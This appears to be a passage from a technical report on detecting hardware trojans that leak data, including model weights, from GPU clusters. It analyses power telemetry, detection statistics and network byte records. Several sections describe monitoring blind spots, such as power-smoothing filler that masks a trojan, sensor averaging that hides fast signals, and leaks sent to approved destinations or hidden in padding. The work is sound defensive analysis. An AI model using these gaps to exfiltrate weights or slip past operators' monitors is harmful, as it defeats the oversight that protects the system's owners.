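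Timing differences can also make a normal GPU look abnormal beside its peers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that power peaks differ by milliseconds between GPUs even in synchronized training. If one GPU drops from 700 to 100 watts five milliseconds after its peers, and a 25-millisecond averaging window covers the drop on each of them, its reading will be 120 watts higher than theirs. In a one-second average, the same delay makes a difference of only 3 watts. The differences around a drop can be much larger than in this example because GPUs do not take their readings at the same instant. The operator can compare the longer averages or leave out the readings around each drop.

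### What resists subtraction

Some differences in power come from the hardware and its settings. Sensor errors differ from card to card, and a hotter chip leaks more current, so it draws more power for the same work. Wang and colleagues found that H100s with a model loaded but no requests drew about 126 watts on most hosts and 78 watts on another. Some rented H100s had power limits of 525 to 599 watts instead of 700. These differences are stable, so an operator can record them once for each machine, but a customer who rents the GPUs may not know that the settings differ.

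Throttling is harder to handle because it comes and goes. GPUs lower their clock speed when they reach a power or temperature limit. When Wang's team set H100s to run at 1,980 megahertz, the chips slowed to a median of 1,830 under load. Meta's control software, Dimmer, also lowers GPUs' power limits when the electrical equipment that feeds them nears its capacity. In one test, Dimmer kept the GPUs of other jobs at lower limits for six minutes after a one-minute high-priority job ended.

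One slow GPU, known as a straggler, can change the readings of its peers. If a synchronized job has to wait for it, the other GPUs spend longer near idle. Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one host and found that the power of the rest of the job fell as well. Comparing GPUs with their peers would still flag the slow host, but comparing them with last week's readings would flag every GPU in the job. The operator needs to check the throttling log before investigating any of them.

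Several customers may share the same hardware. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs have no power or activity counters for each program, so when two programs run on one GPU, the operator cannot tell how much power each one uses. When a customer has the whole GPU, the cloud provider usually gives them direct control of it, so the provider holds the power record, the customer holds the iteration or request log, and neither can calculate a good baseline alone. The provider can sometimes estimate the iteration rate from the power record, but a change in the customer's program will then look like a change in the machine.

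### How much is left over

Repeated runs and predictions by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of the residual, although the researchers were not looking for trojans. The table converts their percentages to watts for a GPU drawing 600 watts.

| What they compared | Typical difference | At 600 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean power in repeated runs of one model on an H200 | within 0.7% | 4 W |
| Measured and predicted mean power, for the runs used to fit the formula | 2.7% | 16 W |
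| Measured and predicted power each second, from logs of real traffic | 2.8% | 17 W |
| Measured and predicted mean power, for a larger model from another family | 6.0% | 36 W |

Knowing the workload reduces the uncertainty in a GPU's power from hundreds of watts to tens of watts or less. Repeated runs matched each other more closely than any prediction matched a measurement, which favors comparing a GPU with measured runs of the same job. But the 0.7% figure for repeated runs applies to averages over several minutes. The steepest power changes in those runs differed by 17%, so two healthy runs can have nearly equal averages and still differ from second to second.

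The prediction for each second also followed the measured trace less closely than the 2.8% figure suggests. The median correlation between the two was 0.83, so the prediction accounts for about 69% of the variance, and the standard deviation of the remainder is about 56% of the measured trace's. That remainder may be only a few watts on a GPU that is almost always busy, but it could be a hundred or more on a server with sudden bursts.

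All these figures come from tests that served models on one to four GPUs. Training jobs on thousands of GPUs may leave a larger residual because of stragglers and network delays, or a smaller one because each GPU can be compared with many peers. An operator would have to measure the residual on its own fleet, starting with GPUs it has good reason to trust.

### Software that fills the gaps

Electric utilities dislike sudden swings in demand. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job with 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Operators now run programs that keep GPUs busy during communication to reduce these swings, and these programs change the power record.

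Choukse and colleagues built one called Firefly, which starts matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity falls too low. It had to check activity every millisecond because the reliable counters update only every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to catch rapid swings. Firefly slowed the main job by less than 5%.

Meta's version runs all the time. Ardestani and colleagues tested it at a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, where monitoring was too slow to start the filler work whenever power dipped. The program sends a steady stream of calculations to the GPU, which can draw nearly 800 watts with no other work running. It also times these calculations. When they take longer than expected, the main job probably needs the same circuits, so the program frees them. The main job slowed by less than 3%, and the pulses from training disappeared from the cluster's power record.

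GB200 chips can also smooth their power use. Nvidia added settings for how quickly power may rise or fall, the lowest level it may reach during a job, and how long it stays there after work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of maximum power on a recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5%.

Smoothing helps a defender because it leaves less variation in ordinary training to hide a trojan. But smoothing software runs useless computation to shape the power draw, just as a trojan might. An operator therefore needs to know what the smoother did before treating unexplained computation as suspicious. A change in the smoother's settings could also move the baseline by hundreds of watts. If the power floor is set at 65% of maximum, a GB200 that can draw 1,200 watts stays at or above 780 watts throughout the job.

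Power smoothing could also hide a trojan's power use. For example, a GPU waiting for its peers might need 700 watts of filler to reach its floor. If a trojan starts using 20 watts, the GPU needs only 680 watts of filler and its total power stays the same. Meta's program might have a similar effect if the trojan competed with it for the same circuits. No one appears to have tested this with a trojan, but it follows from how the controls work. An eavesdropper reading the total power would also lose the signal, at least while the filler was running. Power can still vary above the floor. On the GB200, the highest floor is 90% of the rated maximum and the overshoot limit cannot be set below 110%, which leaves a range of at least 240 watts.

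### Batteries in the rack

Another way to protect the grid is to smooth the power the rack draws from the building without changing how the GPUs run. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that does this with a battery and an electrical filter. When the GPUs suddenly use less power, the rack keeps drawing from the building and charges the battery with the surplus. When they use more, the battery supplies the difference. In the team's test, when power use inside the rack dropped by 80%, the power drawn from the building fell gradually over tens of seconds.

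The GPU's own sensor sits on the rack side of the battery and records the full swing. A meter on the building side records only the smoothed version. Jensen and colleagues limited changes in the rack's draw to 10% of its rated power per second. From their control equation, the battery stage multiplies the height of a wave with frequency f by

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

where β is 0.1 per second. At 5.5 hertz, the factor is about 0.3%, and a 20-watt wave shrinks to 0.06 watts before the electrical filter reduces it further. A 20-watt wave that takes ten minutes per cycle keeps more than 99% of its height. So a defender who wants an outside check on fast signals has to put the meter between the battery and the servers. For slow signals, either side will do.

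Power records from racks without batteries also differ from actual consumption. At Meta's data center, the meter in each rack's power supply sends a value every 100 milliseconds, a processor averages the values over one second, and the monitoring system stores one of these averages every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found that the readings consistently overestimated the rack's consumption, and that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings best matched the sensors on the electrical panels. That correction suits power planning, but it reduces each minute to one number, and a defender would need the original readings.

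### Temperature and site totals

Temperature lags behind power, which smooths out the fast power changes in training. With the same illustrative thermal values as before, a 200-watt wave moves the temperature by 0.3 degrees either way at one cycle a second, and by almost 6 degrees at one cycle every 22 seconds. A temperature record will therefore show checkpoints and long pauses but few individual iterations. Temperature also drifts with the cooling system. Chaudhary and colleagues place cooling changes below 0.1 hertz, the same range in which a temperature signal would be strong enough to read.

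Rack and site meters record the combined power of many GPUs, so their readings vary more when the GPUs' power rises and falls in sync. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows as the square root of the number of GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs each have an independent residual of 17 watts, the total fluctuates by about 1.7 kilowatts. Synchronized swings add up in full, so if the same GPUs all drop by 600 watts at once, the total drops by 6 megawatts. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate a 66.7-megawatt swing for 100,000 H100s, including power lost on the way to the chips.

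An extra 20 watts from one leaking GPU is too small to detect in either total. But if every GPU carried the same trojan and sent the same signal simultaneously, the signals would add up to 200 kilowatts, more than 100 times the independent fluctuation. Peer comparison would miss that leak, though a site meter might record it if the operator could subtract the training swing and no battery had smoothed out the signal.

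## How large a hidden power signal must be to stand out

A hidden signal can be much smaller than the residual around it and still be detectable. When a defender combines many readings in the right way, the signal adds up while the noise tends to cancel. The smallest detectable signal therefore depends on the number of readings and on how much the defender knows about the signal and the noise.

### Setting up the test

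Suppose an operator takes n power readings from one GPU and subtracts the baseline from each to get n residuals. On a healthy GPU, the residuals are noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ watts. Assume for now that they are independent and normally distributed, and that the operator knows σ exactly.

On a leaking GPU, a trojan encodes data by raising or lowering the power, so each residual is noise plus or minus A watts. A is the size of that change after the sensor averages it, which can be much smaller than the change at the chip.

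The operator combines the n residuals into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. A false-alarm rate of α requires the threshold to be z_α standard deviations above the number expected from a healthy GPU. A miss rate of β requires the number expected from a leaking GPU to be z_β standard deviations above the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, z_α is 4.75, and for a miss rate of 10%, z_β is 1.28.

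### When the defender knows the pattern

A defender might know the pattern if engineers had taken apart an infected chip and worked out how its trojan transmits. The defender can then reverse the sign of each residual where the pattern is low, so the signal always contributes +A, and average the results. Reversing signs doesn't change the noise statistically, because it is as likely to be positive as negative.

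On a healthy GPU, this average has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ/√n. On a leaking GPU, it has the same standard deviation and a mean of A. The test works if A is at least z_α + z_β of these standard deviations:

A = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n

Solving for the number of readings gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (σ/A)²

When the noise is normal, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer signals.

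### When the pattern is unknown

If the defender does not know the pattern, the highs and lows cancel in a plain average. Squaring each residual before averaging prevents this by removing the signs. The average square is σ² on a healthy GPU and σ² + A² on a leaking one, so the signal appears as a little extra variance. Radio engineers call a test that detects this excess a power detector or energy detector.

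Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, derive how much this average fluctuates. With n readings of pure noise, its standard deviation is σ²√(2/n), and a weak signal hardly changes that. The excess A² must cover z_α + z_β of these standard deviations:

A² = (z_α + z_β) × σ²√(2/n)

which gives

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × (σ/A)⁴

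If the signal shrinks by half, the defender needs 4 times as many readings when the pattern is known and 16 times as many when it is not. The increase is larger for an unknown pattern because the number of readings needed then grows as the inverse fourth power of the signal's size.

### A worked example

We assume σ is 20 watts because that is close to the typical error of 17 watts in the second-by-second predictions for inference. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 10%, (z_α + z_β)² is about 36.4. For a signal of 1 watt, σ/A is 20, so detecting a known pattern takes 36.4 × 400, or about 14,600 readings. Detecting an unknown pattern takes 2 × 36.4 × 160,000, or about 11.7 million.

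| Signal | Pattern | Readings needed | At ten a second | At one every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 W | known | 14,600 | 24 minutes | 5 days |
| ±1 W | unknown | 11.7 million | 13.5 days | 11 years |
| ±5 W | known | 583 | 58 seconds | 4.9 hours |
| ±5 W | unknown | 18,600 | 31 minutes | 6.5 days |

A log with one reading every 30 seconds can reveal a known pattern only if the defender can tell which part of the pattern each reading measured. For an unknown pattern, the order of the readings doesn't matter, but collecting enough of them would take 11 years, which is longer than most GPUs stay in service.

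The 1-watt rows matter because a one-second average can shrink even a 20-watt wave to about that size. One-second averages reported ten times a second also overlap, so they provide only about one independent reading a second. At that rate, the times in the 1-watt rows rise to about 4 hours and 135 days. The table's times for ten readings a second apply only to short averaging windows, such as the H100's 25 milliseconds.

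A sine wave of height A has half the variance of a two-level signal of the same height, so finding it takes twice as many readings when the defender knows the signal exactly and four times as many when the test uses only variance.

The formula for unknown patterns is inaccurate for strong signals. For a 20-watt signal it gives 73 readings, which is too few for its approximations to hold. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2017) calculates exact error rates for a limited number of readings from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal noise. That distribution gives about 125 readings for the 20-watt signal, so an operator with fast readings and a good baseline would find it in about 13 seconds.

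### Residuals that drift and jump

Real residuals are rarely independent. A GPU that draws more power than predicted now will often still do so a tenth of a second later. Suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation fades steadily as the gap grows. The average squared residual then fluctuates as if the record held about a tenth as many readings, so the unknown 1-watt signal takes 128 days to find instead of 13.5.

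An operator who knows about the correlation can use it to predict each residual from the previous one, then test only the prediction error. This removes most of the slow drift but keeps a signal that changes at random from one reading to the next. In this example, the operator then needs about 130,000 readings, or less than four hours of data. Senevirathne and colleagues' neural network works on the same principle.

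Occasional large residuals, such as those from an unlogged pause, also slow the test because squaring magnifies them. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the residual divided by the square of its variance, measures how prone the data are to such extremes. It is 3 for normal noise, and the number of readings needed is proportional to the kurtosis minus one. With a kurtosis of 10, an unknown pattern takes 4.5 times as long to find as it would in normal noise, or about 61 days for the 1-watt signal.

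### Why longer watching may not help

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows σ exactly. A 1-watt signal raises the variance from 400 to 401 square watts, an increase of 0.25%. A healthy GPU with a σ of 20.025 watts instead of 20 also has a variance of about 401 square watts. If the operator cannot rule out that small difference in σ, more readings will measure the variance more precisely but will not show whether a signal caused the increase.

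The limit follows directly. If σ could be anywhere between a low and a high value on a healthy GPU, the operator has to set the threshold above the high value's square to avoid constant false alarms. A signal on a GPU at the low end stays below the threshold forever unless

A² > σ_high² − σ_low²

If σ lies between 19 and 21 watts, the right-hand side is 80, so this test can miss a signal smaller than 8.9 watts no matter how long the operator watches.

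Radio engineers met the same problem in spectrum sensing, in which a device checks whether a frequency is already in use before transmitting on it. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, call the limit an SNR wall. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, here A²/σ². Below the wall, small errors in the noise model, which they consider unavoidable in any practical system, make a detector fail "no matter how long it can observe the channel".

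In simulations in *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010), an energy detector with a 5% false-alarm rate found the signal more than 99.9% of the time when it had the right noise variance. When the true variance could differ from the expected value by a factor of up to 1.08, the detection rate fell to about 28%. In the worked example, the same uncertainty would hide signals below 7.9 watts.

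*Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) tested whether watching for longer helps detect a weak signal. The signal had 1% of the noise's variance, equivalent to 2 watts in the worked example, and the number of samples rose from 40,000 to 180,000. When the noise variance was known exactly, the energy detector found the signal more often as the number of samples grew. When it was uncertain, the detection rate hardly changed, and the false-alarm rate was far above the 10% limit.

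An operator has to learn σ from clean readings, which also limits the test. Suppose the operator estimates the variance from m readings of a healthy GPU and then tests n readings from a suspect one. Both estimates fluctuate, and the requirement becomes

1/n + 1/m = 1/N

where N is the number of readings needed with a known σ, or 11.7 million for the 1-watt signal. If the clean record has fewer than 11.7 million readings, no value of n is large enough. If the two records are equally long, each needs 23.3 million readings, or 27 days at ten a second. The workload, cooling and software settings would have to stay the same throughout both periods, or the operator would have to correct for every change.

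A trojan's pointless work also raises the GPU's mean power, by A watts if the work alternates between adding 0 and 2A watts. If the GPU's normal mean power were known exactly, this rise would be as easy to detect as a known pattern. But mean power differs by 4 watts between repeated healthy runs. That variation would hide a 1-watt rise, and a 5-watt rise barely exceeds it.

These walls depend on the test and on what the defender knows. An uncertain variance matters much less to a defender who knows the pattern. The sign-reversed average still has a mean of zero on a healthy GPU, so an error in σ shifts the threshold only slightly, and more readings still improve detection. This holds as long as the ordinary workload doesn't follow the same pattern.

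### The square-root law

The two formulas give the smallest detectable signal. A defender also needs to know how much data smaller signals could leak. Bash and colleagues answer this for a sender (Alice), a receiver (Bob) and a warden (Willie) who listens and decides whether Alice is transmitting. In a data center, these are the trojan, the eavesdropper and the operator.

They prove that Alice can send Bob a number of bits proportional to √n in n readings while Willie's false-alarm and miss rates add up to almost 1. Random guessing gives rates that add up to exactly 1, so Willie does hardly better than guessing. If the number of bits Alice sends grows faster than √n, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob cannot decode the message reliably.

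The square root follows from the formula for unknown patterns. As the number of readings n grows, A² must shrink in proportion to 1/√n for the signal to stay hidden. When the signal is weak, the data each reading can carry is proportional to A², so the total over n readings is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

Under the paper's bound for a two-level signal, with σ at 20 watts and ten readings a second, a signal has to stay below about 0.35 watts over a day, or about 0.08 watts over a year, to keep the sum of Willie's error rates above 0.9. If the eavesdropper's readings are as noisy as the operator's, signals at these limits could carry roughly 200 bits in a day and 4,000 in a year. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in a day or two, but a model with 100 billion one-byte weights (800 billion bits) could not leak this way in any realistic time.

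These figures depend on strong assumptions:

- The noise is normal, and its readings are independent.
- Willie knows the strength of his own noise.
- Alice and Bob share a secret long enough to make their signal look random to him.
- Willie knows everything else about their method.

*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the law to many other kinds of noise, still with independent readings and a noise distribution that the warden knows. It also shows that no covert communication is possible if the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range of values.

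*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square-root law for a broad class of channels and identifies when it fails. If the sender can choose signals that together look exactly like silence, the hidden data grows in proportion to n instead of √n. On a GPU, a trojan would have to replace some of the chip's ordinary random variation with its own and keep the same statistics, in which case no test based on those statistics would find it.

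### What a better baseline is worth

An operator can subtract a predicted baseline from the power readings before testing them. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a warden, the party trying to detect the leak, who uses everything he can learn about the ordinary traffic to subtract it before testing. For a given risk of detection, the amount of data that can leak is then proportional to √n and to the variance of the residual, σ². If a better baseline reduced σ from 20 watts to 10, the leak could carry only a quarter as much data.

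Their result also shows that when the noise level changes over time in a way the warden knows, the sender does best by putting most of its power into the noisiest stretches, in proportion to σ⁴. Suppose a server has a σ of 5 watts for 90% of the time and 50 watts during bursts that fill the other 10%. More than 99.9% of the data that could leak undetected would leave during the bursts. The operator would therefore gain a great deal from a baseline that explained the bursts and almost nothing from a better one for the quiet periods.

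The square-root limit does not hold when the operator is permanently unsure of the noise. Yan and colleagues list earlier proofs that a hidden sender can transmit at a steady rate if the warden, here the operator, does not know the exact noise variance, his own channel, or when the message will start. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the variance from their result for the same reason.

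In the example with σ between 19 and 21 watts, a signal just under 8.9 watts could carry about 0.13 bits per reading to an eavesdropper whose readings have 20 watts of noise. At ten readings a second, the signal would leak 14 kilobytes a day for as long as the operator relies on the variance test alone. A 256-bit key would leak in about three minutes instead of a day or two. The 100-billion-weight model would still take about 19,000 years to leak.

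### Signals faster than the sensor

These calculations cover only what the operator's sensor can measure. Bash and colleagues assume that the observer samples fast enough to capture everything in the band the sender uses, but GPU power telemetry usually samples too slowly for that. Averaging over 25 milliseconds reduces a 20-watt wave at around 1,000 cycles a second to at most 0.25 watts. If σ is 20 watts, a variance test would need more than nine years of readings at ten a second to detect the remaining signal.

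An eavesdropper with a faster meter near the power supply would measure the full 20 watts. The square-root law still applies to the operator's readings, but they contain almost none of the signal, so the law places no useful limit on the leak. The √n figures above therefore hold only when the operator's sensor and the eavesdropper's meter measure the same band of frequencies.

### Searching many patterns

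Defenders are often between the two cases, because they may not know the pattern but can list candidates. Checking many candidates takes relatively few extra readings. An operator who tests a million patterns and wants an overall false-alarm rate of one in a million must set the rate for each test at one in a trillion. This raises z_α from 4.75 to 7.03 and multiplies the number of readings needed by 1.9. With each test left at one in a million, the operator should expect about one false alarm for every healthy GPU checked.

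Repeating waves are the easiest hidden signals to search for, because a Fourier transform, which splits a record into waves of different frequencies, tests every frequency at once. To find a 1-watt sine wave, the operator needs about 29,000 readings if its frequency and timing are known and about 54,000 if not. At ten readings a second, collecting them takes 49 and 90 minutes, while a variance test would need 54 days of readings.

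A perfectly steady wave carries no data, however. To send a message, the trojan has to change the wave, which spreads the wave's power over neighboring frequencies. Training iterations also produce peaks at some of these frequencies, and σ is larger there.

If a trojan generates its pattern from a secret 128-bit key, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ candidates. Searching them all would take only about six and a half times as many readings as testing for a known pattern, but nobody can run that many correlations. The square-root law requires a long shared secret because a short key protects the signal only against a defender with limited computing power. If investigators extracted the key from one captured chip, they could test every other GPU with the same key as a known pattern. For a 1-watt signal, the required time would fall from 13.5 days to 24 minutes.

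A trojan might also transmit only occasionally. A one-hour burst of 5 watts raises the average square of a month-long record by too little to notice. A separate test on each hour's 36,000 readings would catch the burst, because it can find an unknown signal as small as about 4.2 watts. The hourly test would miss a constant 1-watt signal that a full-month test would find, so an operator has reason to run both, even though each extra test adds false alarms.

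### Pooling GPUs

If 100 GPUs carry the same trojan and send the same signal at the same moment, the operator can average their residuals. Averaging leaves the signal at 1 watt but reduces independent noise by a factor of 10, to 2 watts. Detecting an unknown pattern then takes about 1,200 readings, or two minutes, instead of 13.5 days. The operator cannot use peer comparison to set the baseline, because that would remove the shared signal.

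If the 100 GPUs send different messages, averaging their readings cancels most of the signal. The operator can instead square the residuals and then average them over all the GPUs. This requires about 117,000 readings from each GPU, or a little over three hours of data.

Pooling the 100 GPUs makes a leak harder to detect if only one is leaking. Averaging shrinks its signal to 0.01 watts but the noise only to 2 watts, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a tenth of its single-GPU value. Testing each GPU separately loses far less sensitivity, because the detection threshold has to rise only slightly to account for running 100 tests.

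Pooling data from many GPUs does not shrink baseline errors that they share. A straggler or an unlogged change in software settings shifts every GPU's residual at once. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives minimum detectable signal-to-noise ratios, or SNR walls, for groups of radio sensors with uncertain noise, whether they combine yes-or-no decisions or measurements. Adding sensors therefore doesn't remove the limit.

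A signal shared by several GPUs makes their residuals rise and fall together, while independent noise does not. The maximum-minimum-eigenvalue detector measures this with the ratio of the largest to the smallest component of variation across the sensors, so the operator does not need to know the overall noise level. But *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proves that this detector also has an SNR wall when the operator does not know exactly how correlated the noise is. GPUs in one training job have strongly correlated power, so the operator would first have to remove the effect of the shared workload from the readings very accurately.

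### False alarms across a fleet

Testing 100,000 GPUs every hour means 2.4 million tests a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a day, while a rate of one in a thousand would produce 2,400. The stricter threshold needs only about twice as many readings to find the same signal.

Real false-alarm rates can be higher than calculated because real residuals differ most from a normal distribution at extreme values. With 2.4 million tests a day across the fleet, the operator can check the rate by counting alarms over a few weeks and adjust the threshold, provided that very few GPUs are actually leaking.

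What an alarm is worth depends on how rare trojans are. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a given GPU is leaking. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a GPU is leaking after it has triggered an alarm:

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

If one of the 100,000 GPUs is leaking, π is one in 100,000. With a 10% miss rate and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, about 90% of alarms are genuine. But if only one fleet in a thousand contains a leaking GPU, π falls to one in 100 million, and with the same error rates only about 0.9% of alarms are genuine.

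Much of the theory on covert signals treats leaking and not leaking as equally likely, as Yan and colleagues note. Wang, Wornell and Zheng call this assumption "clearly unrealistic in practice". Bash and colleagues show that the square-root law still holds when the odds are unequal, but the odds do affect how an operator should set a threshold and respond to an alarm.

An alarm is 900,000 times more likely on a leaking GPU than on a healthy one, so a second test helps a great deal. If the GPU in the rarer scenario triggers another alarm on fresh readings, the chance that it is healthy falls from about 99% to roughly one in 8,000. This calculation assumes that false alarms happen by chance. If the baseline is wrong, for example because a power limit was not recorded, a healthy GPU will trigger the same alarm every time.

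The operator can tell these explanations apart by moving the job to another GPU and giving the suspect GPU a different job. If the excess variance stays with the suspect GPU, its hardware or settings are the cause. If the variance moves with the job, the baseline for that workload is probably wrong.

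## What link counters and flow records show about hidden traffic

A trojan that leaks data over the network may barely change a GPU's power draw, but the data has to travel in packets. Data centers count packets and bytes at many points between a GPU and the outside world. Byte counters are exact, whereas a GPU's power sensor can be off by 5%. However, it is hard to know how many bytes to expect if nothing is leaking.

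### Counters on the GPU

A GPU exchanges data mainly over PCIe, which connects it to the server's central processor, storage and network cards, and NVLink, which connects it to other GPUs. Nvidia's *Field Identifiers*, the list of everything DCGM can record, defines separate counts of bytes sent and received on each. The counts include the payload and the headers, which carry addresses and control information. Bytes leaving the GPU count as sent, so a copy from GPU memory to the server's main memory adds to the sent count.

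DCGM can also report NVLink traffic for each link. On fifth-generation NVLink, it counts packets as well as bytes, so an operator can calculate the mean packet size and notice a flood of unusually small packets.

DCGM Exporter collects much less by default. It records PCIe traffic in each direction and a single NVLink figure for the whole GPU. Cumulative PCIe totals are optional. The default PCIe figures are rates in bytes per second, according to Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. A cumulative total, like the energy counter, still covers any interval that the monitoring system misses, so a defender should turn the totals on.

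Short bursts are less of a problem for link counters than for power readings. NVML's GPM interface, which supplies DCGM's newer per-link NVLink figures, calculates each value from counters that run continuously between two samples. Wassermann and colleagues point out that these counters don't miss spikes between samples, although the samples have to be at least 100 milliseconds apart.

Omnia, an open-source toolkit for setting up clusters, collects telemetry every 10 seconds. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* lists PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic for Nvidia GPUs, and no traffic at all for AMD GPUs. AMD's hardware can supply traffic figures, and *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring* describes an AMD profiler that reads both the accumulated PCIe traffic in megabytes and the current rate.

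### Records from network equipment

A network card counts the bytes and packets that pass through each of its ports, and so does the switch at the other end of the cable. Monitoring software usually reads these totals every 30 seconds to five minutes. Many training clusters use RDMA, which moves data between two machines' memory without involving the operating system. The operating system's traffic statistics can leave out those bytes, so the operator needs the card's hardware counters.

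A port counter doesn't record where the bytes went. With sFlow, a common sampling method, a switch picks about one packet in every N at random. It sends a collector a copy of the packet's first part, often 128 bytes, which contains the addresses. Multiplying the sampled traffic to each destination by N gives an estimate of the total sent there.

Routers can produce flow records using NetFlow, which Cisco developed, or IPFIX, the internet standard based on it. The router makes one record for all packets with the same source, destination, port numbers and protocol, and sends it when the conversation ends. For a long conversation, it sends a record at a set interval, often between one and 30 minutes. Routers on very fast links may build these records from only a sample of packets, and can then miss short conversations entirely.

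Firewalls and proxies at the egress boundary log each connection's destination, how much data it carried in each direction and whether the rules allowed it. Traffic there is light enough that they can usually log every connection.

| Record | What it counts | Typical interval | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU link counters | Bytes on PCIe and NVLink | 10 to 30 seconds | Destinations outside the server, contents, packet timing |
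| Port counters on network cards and switches | Bytes and packets through each port | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | Destinations, contents, packet timing |
| sFlow | The first part of one packet in N | Continuous | All other packets, most of the contents |
| NetFlow and IPFIX | Bytes and packets in each conversation | At its end, or every 1 to 30 minutes | Contents, timing within the conversation |
| Egress logs | Every connection across the boundary | One entry per connection | Encrypted contents, packet timing |

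### Byte accounting

An operator can compare the bytes a job should send with the bytes that devices counted. For training, the expected number follows from how the GPUs pool their results. In one common method, they pass pieces of the results around a ring. If N GPUs each hold S bytes of results, each GPU sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × S

bytes per iteration. With 8 GPUs and 10 gigabytes each, that is 17.5 gigabytes. If an iteration takes two seconds, a leak of 10 megabits per second adds 2.5 megabytes to it, or 0.014%.

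A difference that small would be hopeless to find in a power reading, but byte counts might reveal it, because a job that repeats the same steps should send almost the same number of bytes every time. Control messages, checkpoints and retransmissions make the counts vary, so the operator would have to measure how closely real counts repeat. The communication software can also switch methods, so a count from a trusted run is a safer baseline than the formula.

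For inference, the server's request log records the size of every response. These sizes, plus an allowance for headers, should add up to the outgoing traffic.

The operator can also compare the counts at the two ends of a link. NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs within a server, has its own counters for each port, and so does the Ethernet or InfiniBand switch beyond the network card. The comparison is more useful when different companies made the two devices, because one trojan is then unlikely to be in both. It is therefore less useful between a GPU and an NVSwitch, since Nvidia makes both.

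If a trojan sent bytes that the GPU's own counter left out, the switch would report more than the GPU. But if the GPU counts every byte correctly, both ends include the leak and agree with each other. Only the comparison with the expected number can then reveal it. (Whether a trojan could also falsify the GPU's counter is a question of trust in the readings.)

Byte totals from link counters and flow records never match exactly because software reads them at slightly different moments. On a link carrying 200 gigabits per second, a 10-millisecond gap makes them differ by 250 megabytes. A leak of 10 megabits per second takes 200 seconds to add that much. If the totals are cumulative, the timing error stays at about 250 megabytes while the leaked data keeps adding up, reaching 4.5 gigabytes after an hour.

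Other errors grow with the traffic. Devices may count different headers, and a 0.1% mistake in the conversion is 200 megabits per second on that link, 20 times the leak. Links also resend damaged packets. The operator can correct the totals using Nvidia's counters for resent, malformed and dropped NVLink packets.

### Leaks that add no bytes

Byte accounting can't find a message in the spacing of packets, because the spacing doesn't change the total.

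NVSwitch also sorts the delays at each port into bins labeled low, medium, high and panic, and counts the delays in each. A channel that works by congesting NVLink, as NVBleed does, might increase the number of long delays, but so would ordinary congestion. The message would be in the order of the delays, which the bins don't preserve.

To recover the order of packets, an analyst would need to capture them with precise timestamps. On a full 200-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets, keeping 64 bytes of each would take about 92 terabytes of storage a day.

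Data hidden in header fields is easier to look for. An sFlow sample includes the packet's headers, so an analyst can check for nonzero values in a field that should always be zero. Randomly sampling 1 in 10,000 packets is enough to catch a field that a trojan changes in every packet, but not one that it changes a few times a day. Flow records keep only some of the header fields.

A trojan could also replace legitimate bytes with its own data, for example in padding that the receiver ignores. The byte count and destination would stay the same, and sFlow would rarely copy enough of the packet to include the altered bytes. To detect the change, the operator would have to know what those bytes should have been.

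### Following a 10-megabit leak

A steady leak of 10 megabits per second would copy out a model with 100 billion one-byte weights in about 22 hours. That is 0.005% of the traffic on a cluster link carrying 200 gigabits per second, and 0.5% on an egress link carrying 2 gigabits per second. The leak is unlikely to stand out by volume alone on either link. If the egress traffic varies by 10% over the day, that variation is 200 megabits per second, 20 times the leak.

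The leak's destination can reveal it. At 1,500 bytes per packet, the leak sends about 833 packets per second. A switch that samples 1 packet in 10,000 would pick about 300 of the leak's packets in an hour, out of about 60,000 samples from the egress link. If all 300 go to an address that no server has contacted before, the operator can notice them without statistical analysis.

The operator can also estimate the leak's rate from the samples. With 300 samples, the random error is about 6%, so the estimate would typically fall between 9.4 and 10.6 megabits per second.

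Sampling is more likely to miss small transfers. If 1 in 10,000 packets is sampled, a transfer needs about 30,000 packets, or 45 megabytes, to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. A 32-byte encryption key fits in one packet, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. An unsampled flow record or a firewall log would list that packet's conversation regardless of its size.

An attacker could spread the leak over many addresses or send it to one the servers already use, such as a large cloud service. A leak spread over 300 addresses would leave an average of one sample per address per hour. An operator can block the spread-out leak by allowing connections only to approved destinations, but a leak to an approved destination still blends in with legitimate traffic.

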